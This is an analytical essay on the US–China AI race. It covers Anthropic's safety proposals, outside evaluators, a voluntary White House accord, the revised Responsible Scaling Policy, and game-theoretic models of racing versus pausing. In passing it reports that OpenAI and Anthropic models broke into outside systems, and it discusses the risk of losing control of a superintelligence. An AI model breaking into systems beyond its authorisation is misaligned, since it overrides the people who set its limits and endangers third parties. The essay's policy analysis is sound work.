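It is also unclear how much of the programme was due to Anthropic. OpenAI linked the assessments to its White House commitments in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and took this as a sign that the company was walking it back. OpenAI had also been using outside assessors for some time, as it described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), ten months before Amodei's essay. Anthropic's example did clearly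 add the promise of access like an employee's, but OpenAI has fulfilled that part least.

Anthropic eventually went further. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays for the work and which was already its business partner. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October Anthropic also brought in six METR researchers, giving them company laptops and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. It can remove narrow categories of information from their reports but gave up the right to block them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

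Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the comparison has limits. A security specialist says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Karpf (2026) adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a damning report, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

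The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks like a larger success. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, 17 days after the essay. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of this. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had not joined the September exchange of pledges, and by signing they accepted outside auditing. But the Accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree on a test it expects to pass.

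Amodei observes that the Accord advocated steps similar to his, but that does not mean he caused it. His essay may have affected the timing or the wording, but the White House had other reasons to act. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Trump had issued an order on the review of frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and the Accord has a clause on that problem. The Accord also left out the essay's central idea. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

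The most important evidence against the race to the top comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first version in 2023 and pledged in it to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. By the end of 2024 several competitors had similar documents, although governments had also asked for them at a summit in Seoul. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

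Revising such a policy can be reasonable. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had described such commitments as early drafts that companies should try out and improve. Amodei says that under a rigid list of requirements, a company can spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, while large risks go unlisted. That is a good reason to change which tests a model must pass, but it does not explain why the decision to pause should depend on how far behind a competitor is. That condition applies the race argument to companies, and in this case the competitors influenced the company that was trying to set an example.

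So far, companies have followed Anthropic on measures that slow them down only slightly. OpenAI did pause some training in 2026, but it did so after security incidents of its own. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that after September both companies promised to invest more in safety and took steps to slow development, yet both kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released two in November.

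### Spending a lead

Both versions of the argument assume that a leader can use its lead to delay. If the follower keeps up its pace, a leader who is L months ahead can delay at most L months and stay in front. If it also wants to keep a reserve of R months, it can delay at most L − R months. It can use those months only once unless it rebuilds the lead.

How long a company can delay without falling behind depends on its closest competitor, which is usually another American company. Amodei called Anthropic's delay of six weeks "very substantial". If the next developer were three months behind, that delay would use up half the lead. If all the American developers slowed down together, they could use their longer lead over China without changing their order. This is why the second step of Amodei's plan matters so much for gaining time.

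The speed limit on recursive self-improvement would cut into the American lead with each new generation of models. If each 90-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 90 days, four generations would use up a one-year lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Still, the United States could not keep such a rule indefinitely and stay ahead unless China accepted a similar one or chip controls kept extending the lead. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two requests are compatible, but only if the United States actually uses the wider lead to slow down.

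Critics doubt that any leader will slow down. If its lead is short, it can say it has nothing to spare, as Anthropic's revised policy allows. Even with a long lead, it can argue that it is ahead because it never slowed down. Bessent refuses a pause although he thinks the American position is very strong. Commercial pressure also discourages slowing down. Karpf pointed out in September that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November.

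Anthropic's own pace gives the critics more support. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. At double speed, a year brings as much progress as 24 months did before, and it would still have brought about 21 months' worth if all progress had stopped during the six-week delay. The delay gave Anthropic some time to improve its security, but it offset only a small part of the acceleration.

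Anthropic can answer that it has now given up part of its lead, which the critics said it would not do. No incident forced the delay, and moving so many technical staff to safety work is a large sacrifice. thezvi, who criticises Amodei on much else, agrees with him that the lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But six weeks is a small test, and a harder one will come if Anthropic's safety work is unfinished in January and a competitor is about to release a better model.

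Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Under his fifth principle, the authorities could halt a training run regardless of what the company thought of its competitive position. Such a law would let people who do not profit from keeping the lead decide whether to give up any of it. The law's chances improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto it.

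## The case against racing

Trump and Amodei disagree about how much of the American lead to give up, but both value it highly. Critics of racing make two objections, often in the same article. One is that racing is self-defeating, because a prize large enough to justify the race would also make the race extremely dangerous. The other is that AI development has no finish line, so coming first benefits the winner much less than the racers expect. Most of these critics are arguing against a country speeding up to win, and their arguments are weaker against someone who only wants to keep the present speed.

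### Why racing might be self-defeating

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasise that racing leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less about how to control it. Racing also makes some of their work less useful, because much of it tests whether a model is dangerous, and a developer that feels unable to stop has little use for the results.

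If AI progress slowed, researchers would have longer to study each new model before the next one arrived. Supporters of racing can still argue that safety research needs more capable models, and that those models could do some of the research. This is a good objection to halting for years at a low level of capability, but under a slowdown researchers would still get the more capable models.

Making AI always do what its developers intend would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. Somebody could still use an obedient system to seize power, or fear of such a system could start a war. Societies might also break down under a series of rapid disruptions, or people might gradually hand over control to AI because anyone who refused would fall behind. Governments would have to address these problems largely through laws, treaties and institutions,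 which take time however good the models are.

The argument that racing could lead to war starts from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power is fairly safe from conquest as long as it can retaliate after an attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if Chinese leaders came to believe an American superintelligence could find their submarines and missile launchers, or shoot down their missiles, China might attack before the Americans finished building it. China could begin with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and hope that the war stayed small.

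Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without seriously risking such an attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

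Rendall and colleagues share the worry but give several reasons to doubt that a preventive attack would happen. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not do enough damage. They also find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, and cite Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on this point. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

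Some scholars are less worried. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. Her case is strongest if the ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, because a race would shorten it. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less to gain by winning the race.

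However, Chinese leaders may not know that Fearon is right. If they believe superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage, they have a motive to attack, whether or not the belief is true. But the winner gains that advantage only if it is real. If everyone overestimates superintelligence, racing risks war for a fairly ordinary benefit.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope to prevent a race through "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each government expects its rivals to sabotage any project that might produce a superintelligence and so does not start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay a race but would not last. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous project will no longer need a huge data centre that a rival can find and hit. If sabotage became too difficult, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and one side might fire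 them at a data centre it had wrongly identified.

A government can take the risk of war seriously without slowing down AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter hostile ones, however fast AI progresses.

Winning the race would also be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence, possibly a single company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States as well as over China. A superintelligence would have to be able to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can. But a small group working quickly and in secret is badly placed to decide which orders are illegal, and the public could not hold that group to account.

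Supporters of racing can answer that American courts and elections would have at least some chance of restraining the winner, while China has no comparable checks. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable if the country kept its democratic character. But an American victory could be better than a Chinese one and still be worse than having no winner.

### Which step a racer can deny

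Katzke and Futerman combine these dangers in a single inference, the "trap" of their title. Racers assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, a rival has a reason to attack. The system could also defeat the armies of great powers, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. Keeping control would be hard, because a decisive advantage probably requires capabilities to jump too quickly for rivals to respond, and safety researchers would have no more time than the rivals. The argument is attractive because it relies on what racers already believe and hardly needs a separate estimate of the danger.

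The last step, from saying that racing is very dangerous to saying that a country should not race, is the easiest to deny. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which it fails. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it should race. That conclusion would reverse if the risks of war and of dictatorship at home, assuming they are just as bad, added more than 10 percentage points to the danger of racing. It would also reverse if the 20 per cent fell below 10, for instance because China had also agreed not to build a superintelligence.

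Katzke and Futerman rely mostly on such an agreement. They argue that both countries would prefer that neither built a superintelligence, so each would hold back if it could check that the other was doing the same. The self-defeat argument therefore works only if "No other means" is false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to conceding this. They take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain its opponent will race regardless. They deny only that anybody can be certain of this.

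Without an agreement, the motive to race can grow along with the danger. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes what it calls the "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. Both governments might race even if they fully understand this dynamic.

Supporters of racing can also argue that a rival might take AI seriously enough to compete but not seriously enough to attack. A government needs only moderate confidence in AI to pay for data centres, which are useful anyway, but it would want to be nearly certain before bombing another country's. So China could be confident enough to give the United States a reason to hurry but too doubtful to start a war. Katzke and Futerman treat awareness as something a government either has or lacks, which makes this possibility easy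 to miss.

Finally, a decisive advantage might come gradually. A chip embargo could leave China a little further behind every year, with no single moment when an attack seemed necessary. The Soviet Union fell far behind the United States in computing in the 1970s and 1980s and did not go to war over it. Katzke and Futerman think a slow route is less likely to work, because the loser would see the result coming and have years to interfere, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders. The Soviet case also offers limited reassurance, since the American lead in computing left the Soviet nuclear deterrent intact.

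The trap argument therefore applies most strongly to supporters of racing who expect a sudden leap to overwhelming power. It mostly does not apply to those who want only a modest lead, but they cannot also claim, as Bessent does, that nothing else would matter if China won.

### Electricity, cars and computers

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander doubts that a country gains much by developing a technology first. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, but he got rich without making America dominant, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford succeeded with cars, but Toyota and Tesla later did too. The pioneers of computing came from several countries, and Taiwan is now the centre of chip manufacturing.

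Alexander thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not, and there is no slightly worse version. He compares AI to the stealth bomber, where America's rivals had planes that were somewhat worse and somewhat easier to detect. A country two years behind in AI would likewise have somewhat worse AI.

His examples mostly involve rich countries catching up with one another. A supporter of racing could point to the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, in which steam-powered warships helped Britain defeat China. Steam was a general technology much like electricity, and it shifted the balance of power. But Britain was decades ahead, so the war shows the danger of falling very far behind and is weak evidence about a lead of six months.

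Alexander allows one exception. Being first would matter enormously if AI could improve itself extremely fast, because China might be six months ahead when Americans went to bed and have nuclear fusion and starships by morning. But nobody would have time to correct the system at one level before it reached a vastly higher one, so he expects that it would no longer do what its makers wanted, whichever country they came from. He says many supporters of racing are inconsistent, calling AI just another technology when someone raises the alignment problem but insisting that the country cannot risk any delay when someone suggests working on it.

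Alexander wrote this before GPT-5 came out, and he doubted that self-improvement could be so fast because AI developers were short of compute. The exception is harder to dismiss now that Anthropic, by METR's estimate, is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though that is still far slower than an overnight leap. Alexander hardly discusses the speeds between these two, at which a six-month lead would matter a great deal in a war but developers could still test each model before building the next. Advocates of racing who want to answer his charge should argue that progress will fall in that range.

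### Whether the inventor gets the power

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a lead in AI is hard to keep because knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it worked. But competitors now knew that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

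Critics of racing accept that a few technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and practical skills that nobody can learn from a published paper. Supporters of racing might reply that frontier AI increasingly depends on factories too, since it needs so many chips and so much electricity. If so, the American lead in compute could last longer than any lead in ideas.

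Arbel and Tokson also doubt that recursive self-improvement would make a lead permanent. They expect hardware shortages, power shortages and diminishing returns to slow the leader, so that competitors catch up soon after they begin recursive self-improvement themselves. This is plausible only if returns do diminish.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically because many of its industries adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and it trained enough engineers to use them. In the 1980s Japan seemed about to overtake the United States through consumer electronics and memory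 chips, but computers spread more widely through American business.

Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied the same idea to war. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their view, a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. RAND (2026) describes the competition between countries as a "pentathlon" of five related races, including one to develop AGI, one for its military benefits and one to adopt AI throughout the economy. A country could win the race to develop AGI but lose the races for military benefits and economic adoption.

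Ding's theory is another reason to think a pause in training would put a country at little disadvantage if its businesses and armed forces kept adopting existing models.

The best reply to Ding's theory is that AI may spread much faster than earlier technologies. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to make good use of electric motors, which took decades, whereas a company can start using a new model on the day it is released. A capable enough AI might even reorganise the company itself. Some military uses also need hardly any diffusion. A small team with the best model could break into an enemy's networks even if the rest of the economy hadn't changed. Ding's theory is therefore more convincing about economic growth than about cyberwarfare, where the case for staying ahead is also strongest.

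### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing what the United States would do if it got AGI a year or two before China. In Gwern's scenario, China's leaders would see their mistake and begin a crash programme, knowing that AGI was possible and able to steal or imitate much of the American work. The United States would have perhaps a year as the only country with AGI. Gwern does not accept "ask the AGI" as an answer to what it would do with that year, because the AGI could only suggest things that people were already unwilling to do.

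One possible answer is that the United States could use its AI to break into Chinese data centres and sabotage the work there. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also works, considers this in the forum essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. He compares it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and much of the effort went into gathering intelligence, which is harder to automate than writing code. China has far more engineers than Iran and would be expecting an attack.

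Air strikes would destroy the buildings more reliably but would mean war with a nuclear power. Mateusz points out that the United States did not strike the Soviet Union first in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s. Sabotage and bombing would also cause only a delay, so the United States might have to repeat them every few years.

Another answer is a treaty. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead to set up an international safety regime on its own terms. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that democracies combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI, until their adversaries were better off accepting than competing. A treaty would require the United States to give away part of what it had won, and probably to accept inspections of its own data centres. It would also have to reach a deal before China caught up, since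 its bargaining power would shrink every month. And China would have good reason to distrust promises from a country that would soon be able to break them with impunity. If the aim is a treaty, the two governments could try to negotiate one before either has that power.

The United States could also try to make its lead permanent by withholding chips from China and using its own AI to develop better AI. This would avoid an immediate attack, but it would mean an indefinite confrontation, and the United States could not use up any of its lead to work on safety unless the lead kept growing. China would have a strong reason to build its own chip industry. The motive for a preventive attack would also grow as the policy succeeded.

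Alternatively, the United States could simply enjoy the economic growth. Gwern imagines growth of more than 10 per cent for a year. A year of growth at 10 per cent instead of 2 per cent would leave the economy about 8 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Any government would be glad of that, but it would be hard to justify a serious risk of losing control of AI for that gain.

Racers have a good reply to Gwern, which is that they may not need a plan for victory. They want to prevent China from being the only country with AGI for a year, and being first achieves that even if the United States then does nothing with its lead. But this reply doesn't explain why a one-year lead would be so useful to China if it is of so little use to the United States. American nuclear weapons would deter Chinese air strikes just as Chinese ones deter American air strikes. Racers have to argue that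 China would be willing to do things with its lead that the United States would not. That may be true, but it is a claim about the Chinese government's intentions, and racers should defend it as one.

### Where the two objections conflict

Critics who make the self-defeat argument accept Prize, at least for the sake of argument, but dispute Ranking because they think the dangers of speed are at least as bad as losing the lead. Those who raise the finish-line objection dispute Prize and need not dispute Ranking. Critics who make both objections risk contradicting themselves. China has little reason to bomb American data centres if being first in AI brings no more than being first in electricity did. And if a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, the history of machine tools is a poor guide to what it would do.

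Arbel and Tokson run into this problem. They write that an American lead in AI is "not qualitatively different" from a lead in any other globally competitive industry, but they later call the strategic advantages of superintelligence "potentially enormous". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid the problem by taking the objections in turn. They first grant that AGI would give a decisive advantage and argue that racing would still be too dangerous, then question whether AGI would give such an advantage. Faced with both objections, supporters of racing must say whether the advantage is enormous or ordinary and answer the objection that applies.

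Someone could also consistently accept much of both views. Mateusz thinks an AI system could be able to destabilise or even take over civilisation without being able to reliably shift the world order in one country's favour. In that case, the extraordinary danger and the lack of an extraordinary prize would each make racing a mistake.

The best reply to both objections is that AI might give its leader a large advantage for a year or so, especially in cyberwarfare, without making that leader all-powerful or escaping the leader's control. Neither objection refutes this view, but anyone who holds it has given up the strong form of Prize and can no longer reject every pause on principle.

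## When racing is the rational choice: the game theory

A government that takes both the prize and the danger seriously still has to guess what its rival will do. If China would race anyway, an American pause may achieve little, but if China would pause as long as the United States did, American racing could prevent an agreement that both countries wanted. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, compares what each side would get from every combination of their choices.

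People on both sides of the debate often call the rivalry a prisoner's dilemma, after a thought experiment that came out of RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two captured partners in crime can each betray the other or keep silent. Betrayal is the dominant choice, meaning that each does better by betraying whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both betrayed. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay that rejects the label, finds this structure in the usual case for racing, including Aschenbrenner's.

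In a stag hunt, each player's best choice depends on what the other does. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but will go after it only if sure that the other will too. If the AI race is a stag hunt, each country will pause if it is confident that the other will, and race if it is not. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence. In a simpler case, racing is so dangerous that a country should pause even if its rival does not.

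### One example, three games

A single example with illustrative numbers can produce all three games. A country that races alone gets +10, and the country left behind gets −10. If both race or both pause, neither gains on the other, so each gets 0. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, with probability 0.10 if one country races and 0.15 if both do. In a catastrophe, each country gets −D instead of whatever it would otherwise have received.

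A country that races alone therefore has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × D, and the other expects 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × D. If both race, each expects −0.15 × D. Each cell in the tables gives the American payoff, then the Chinese one.

With D = 20, a catastrophe is twice as bad as being left behind:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0, 0 | −11, 7 |
| United States races | 7, −11 | −3, −3 |

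The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (a payoff of 7 rather than 0) or races (−3 rather than −11). The same is true of China, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get −3, although both could have had 0 by pausing.

With D = 120, the game becomes a stag hunt:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0, 0 | −21, −3 |
| United States races | −3, −21 | −18, −18 |

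If China pauses, the United States now prefers to pause too, because even a successful sprint is not worth the added danger, but if China races, the United States still prefers to race. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone.

With D = 200, pausing is dominant:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
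| United States pauses | 0, 0 | −29, −11 |
| United States races | −11, −29 | −30, −30 |

The game changes at D = 90, where racing alone stops being worth the risk, and again at D = 180, where joining a race the rival has already begun stops being worth it. So anyone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction is in the prisoner's dilemma and has a coherent reason to race. For someone who thinks the danger is a hoax, D = 0 and there is no dilemma, because both countries race and lose nothing by it.

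When D is between 90 and 180, the decision depends on how likely the United States thinks China is to pause. At D = 120, the United States should pause if it thinks the chance is above 50 per cent. That threshold rises to 80 per cent at D = 100 and falls to 20 per cent at D = 150. A treaty can therefore help without being perfectly reliable, and the worse the catastrophe, the less reliable it has to be.

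The example also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If China is already racing, the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.10 to 0.15 when the United States joins the race. If it stayed at 0.10, pausing alone would never be the better choice, however large D was, because the United States would fall behind without making anyone safer.

### Safety, speed and enmity

In the example, a country either races or pauses. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team developing AI chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, where c is its capability. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

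A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Simple algebra gives the result when there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ and the leader has chosen a safety level of s.

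- To win, the follower has to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Its chance of success, and so its expected payoff, would then be just under s − Δ.
- If the follower accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower. It expects s(1 − e).
- The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team.

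With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The follower could win only by cutting its safety below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of at most 0.2. It already expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by doing this. The leader could take full precautions if the lead doubled to 0.6 or if enmity halved to 0.3.

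This supports Anthropic's claim that a longer lead would make AI safer, and so gives some support to chip controls. But enmity matters just as much as the lead. If an embargo doubled both the American lead and the enmity between the two countries, the leader would be no safer than before. The formula doesn't support officials who want to keep the whole lead, because if its lead is too short for full precautions, the leader uses all of it on safety and finishes only just ahead.

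Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be, because it is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster. In the earlier example, success was worth +10 and a rival's success −10, a loss of 20 points. With D = 20, a disaster would be 30 points worse than success, so enmity is 20/30, or about 0.67. With D = 200, it is 20/210, or about 0.10. A lead of 0.1 would allow a safety level of only 0.15 in the first case but full safety in the second. So if two governments both came to fear a disaster more, they could make the race much safer without liking each other any better.

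Some other results depend on how much capabilities vary between teams. If they vary by as much as full precautions would slow a team down, and enmity is at its maximum, the formulas give two teams that know each other's capabilities a 67 per cent chance of disaster. Halving enmity lowers it to 42 per cent, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 83 per cent. If the two teams knew nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, the chance would be only 50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information could be dangerous. The danger arises because a team that learns its rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

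The model's main weakness is that each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers can watch their rivals for years and adjust, which considerably changes the effect of information.

### Four outcomes for two states

Most critics of a ban on superintelligence assume that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, which answered a call for a ban by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. But a country in a prisoner's dilemma would invest heavily, and so would a country in a stag hunt that expects its rival to race. Alibaba's plans are therefore poor evidence about what China would do if the United States paused.

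Roussel and colleagues model the rivalry with four variables: the capability gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. Winning safely is worth 1, while the harm from losing control has no upper limit. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes full precautions, which slows it down.

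The analysis produces four possible outcomes, which the preprint calls worlds:

- Safe Harmony: both states pause.
- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Trust: both would pause if each were sure of the other, as in a stag hunt.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, and the follower races to overtake it.

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is slightly broader, because racing doesn't have to be the dominant strategy for both states. The leader might be willing to pause if the follower did, but it races because the follower will race in any case.

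The formulas in the appendix show how sensitive these outcomes are. If the two states are level, the formulas give roughly these thresholds for the cost of losing control.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | A state pauses if its rival does, above | A state pauses even if its rival races, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the winner's advantage is at its highest and there is little uncertainty about whether the prize exists, a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A smaller advantage or more uncertainty makes a pause easier. The New Indian Express points out that Trump and Bessent, in their statements about China winning, assume the largest possible advantage, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

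The same opinion piece calls Amodei's first essay a Subversion document, because he expects China to keep racing and wants to restrict its chips to stop it from catching up. It objects that Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. This is correct, but chip controls can still lower the risk by making the follower less likely to win. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the speed it would gain by racing. By the formulas, a follower that raced against a pausing leader would win 38 per cent of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 6 per cent. If chip controls increased the lead to 0.5, the follower would still race, but it would win only 3 per cent of the time and the chance of catastrophe would fall below 1 per cent.

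Roussel and colleagues' use of the word "pause" is misleading, however. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and a state that pauses against an equally capable racer still has an 18 per cent chance of winning. Their pause therefore resembles slow and very careful development more than a halt. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, its pause would leave the risk at 15 per cent and hand victory to the rival, so a state would never gain by pausing against a racer. Even under a real halt, though, part of their result still holds, because two states could each prefer a mutual pause if each trusted the other to keep it.

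They also argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the international summits of 2023 and 2024. Much of this evidence is from before Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order, and polls of Americans are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

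RAND has published its own game-theoretic work. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also consider what states earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI and what they believe about its costs and timing, according to Roussel and colleagues. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, develops a series of games and finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. In Root's extension, as in the illustrative example, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much danger one includes.

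### Companies that can watch each other

Amodei's September essay prompted the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) to ask, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whether companies that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them to. They imagine two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and change it at any time. Safety knowledge improves steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm's models. There is no danger as long as the best model is no more capable than safety knowledge can handle. Once it is more capable than that, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and it becomes more likely the further the best model gets ahead.

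A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. The firms' behaviour changes at two levels of it:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt.
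- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is low, each firm can do better by racing than it would under permanent pacing, whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, a leader at the safety line gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

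In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and a leader that chooses to slow down lets it do so. The two then advance together as safety knowledge improves. If safety starts too far behind, the leader may keep racing instead of waiting. Applied to countries, this would mean the United States letting China catch up in exchange for a safer pace, and it would be hard to persuade a government that values its lead more than safety to accept that.

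The threat of a race can also keep the pace down. Each firm can promise to go slowly as long as the other does, and to race forever if it catches the other cheating. If the hazard is low enough for this threat to be credible, it works if and only if both firms prefer going slowly forever to racing. A country that wants an agreement therefore has a reason to remain able to race.

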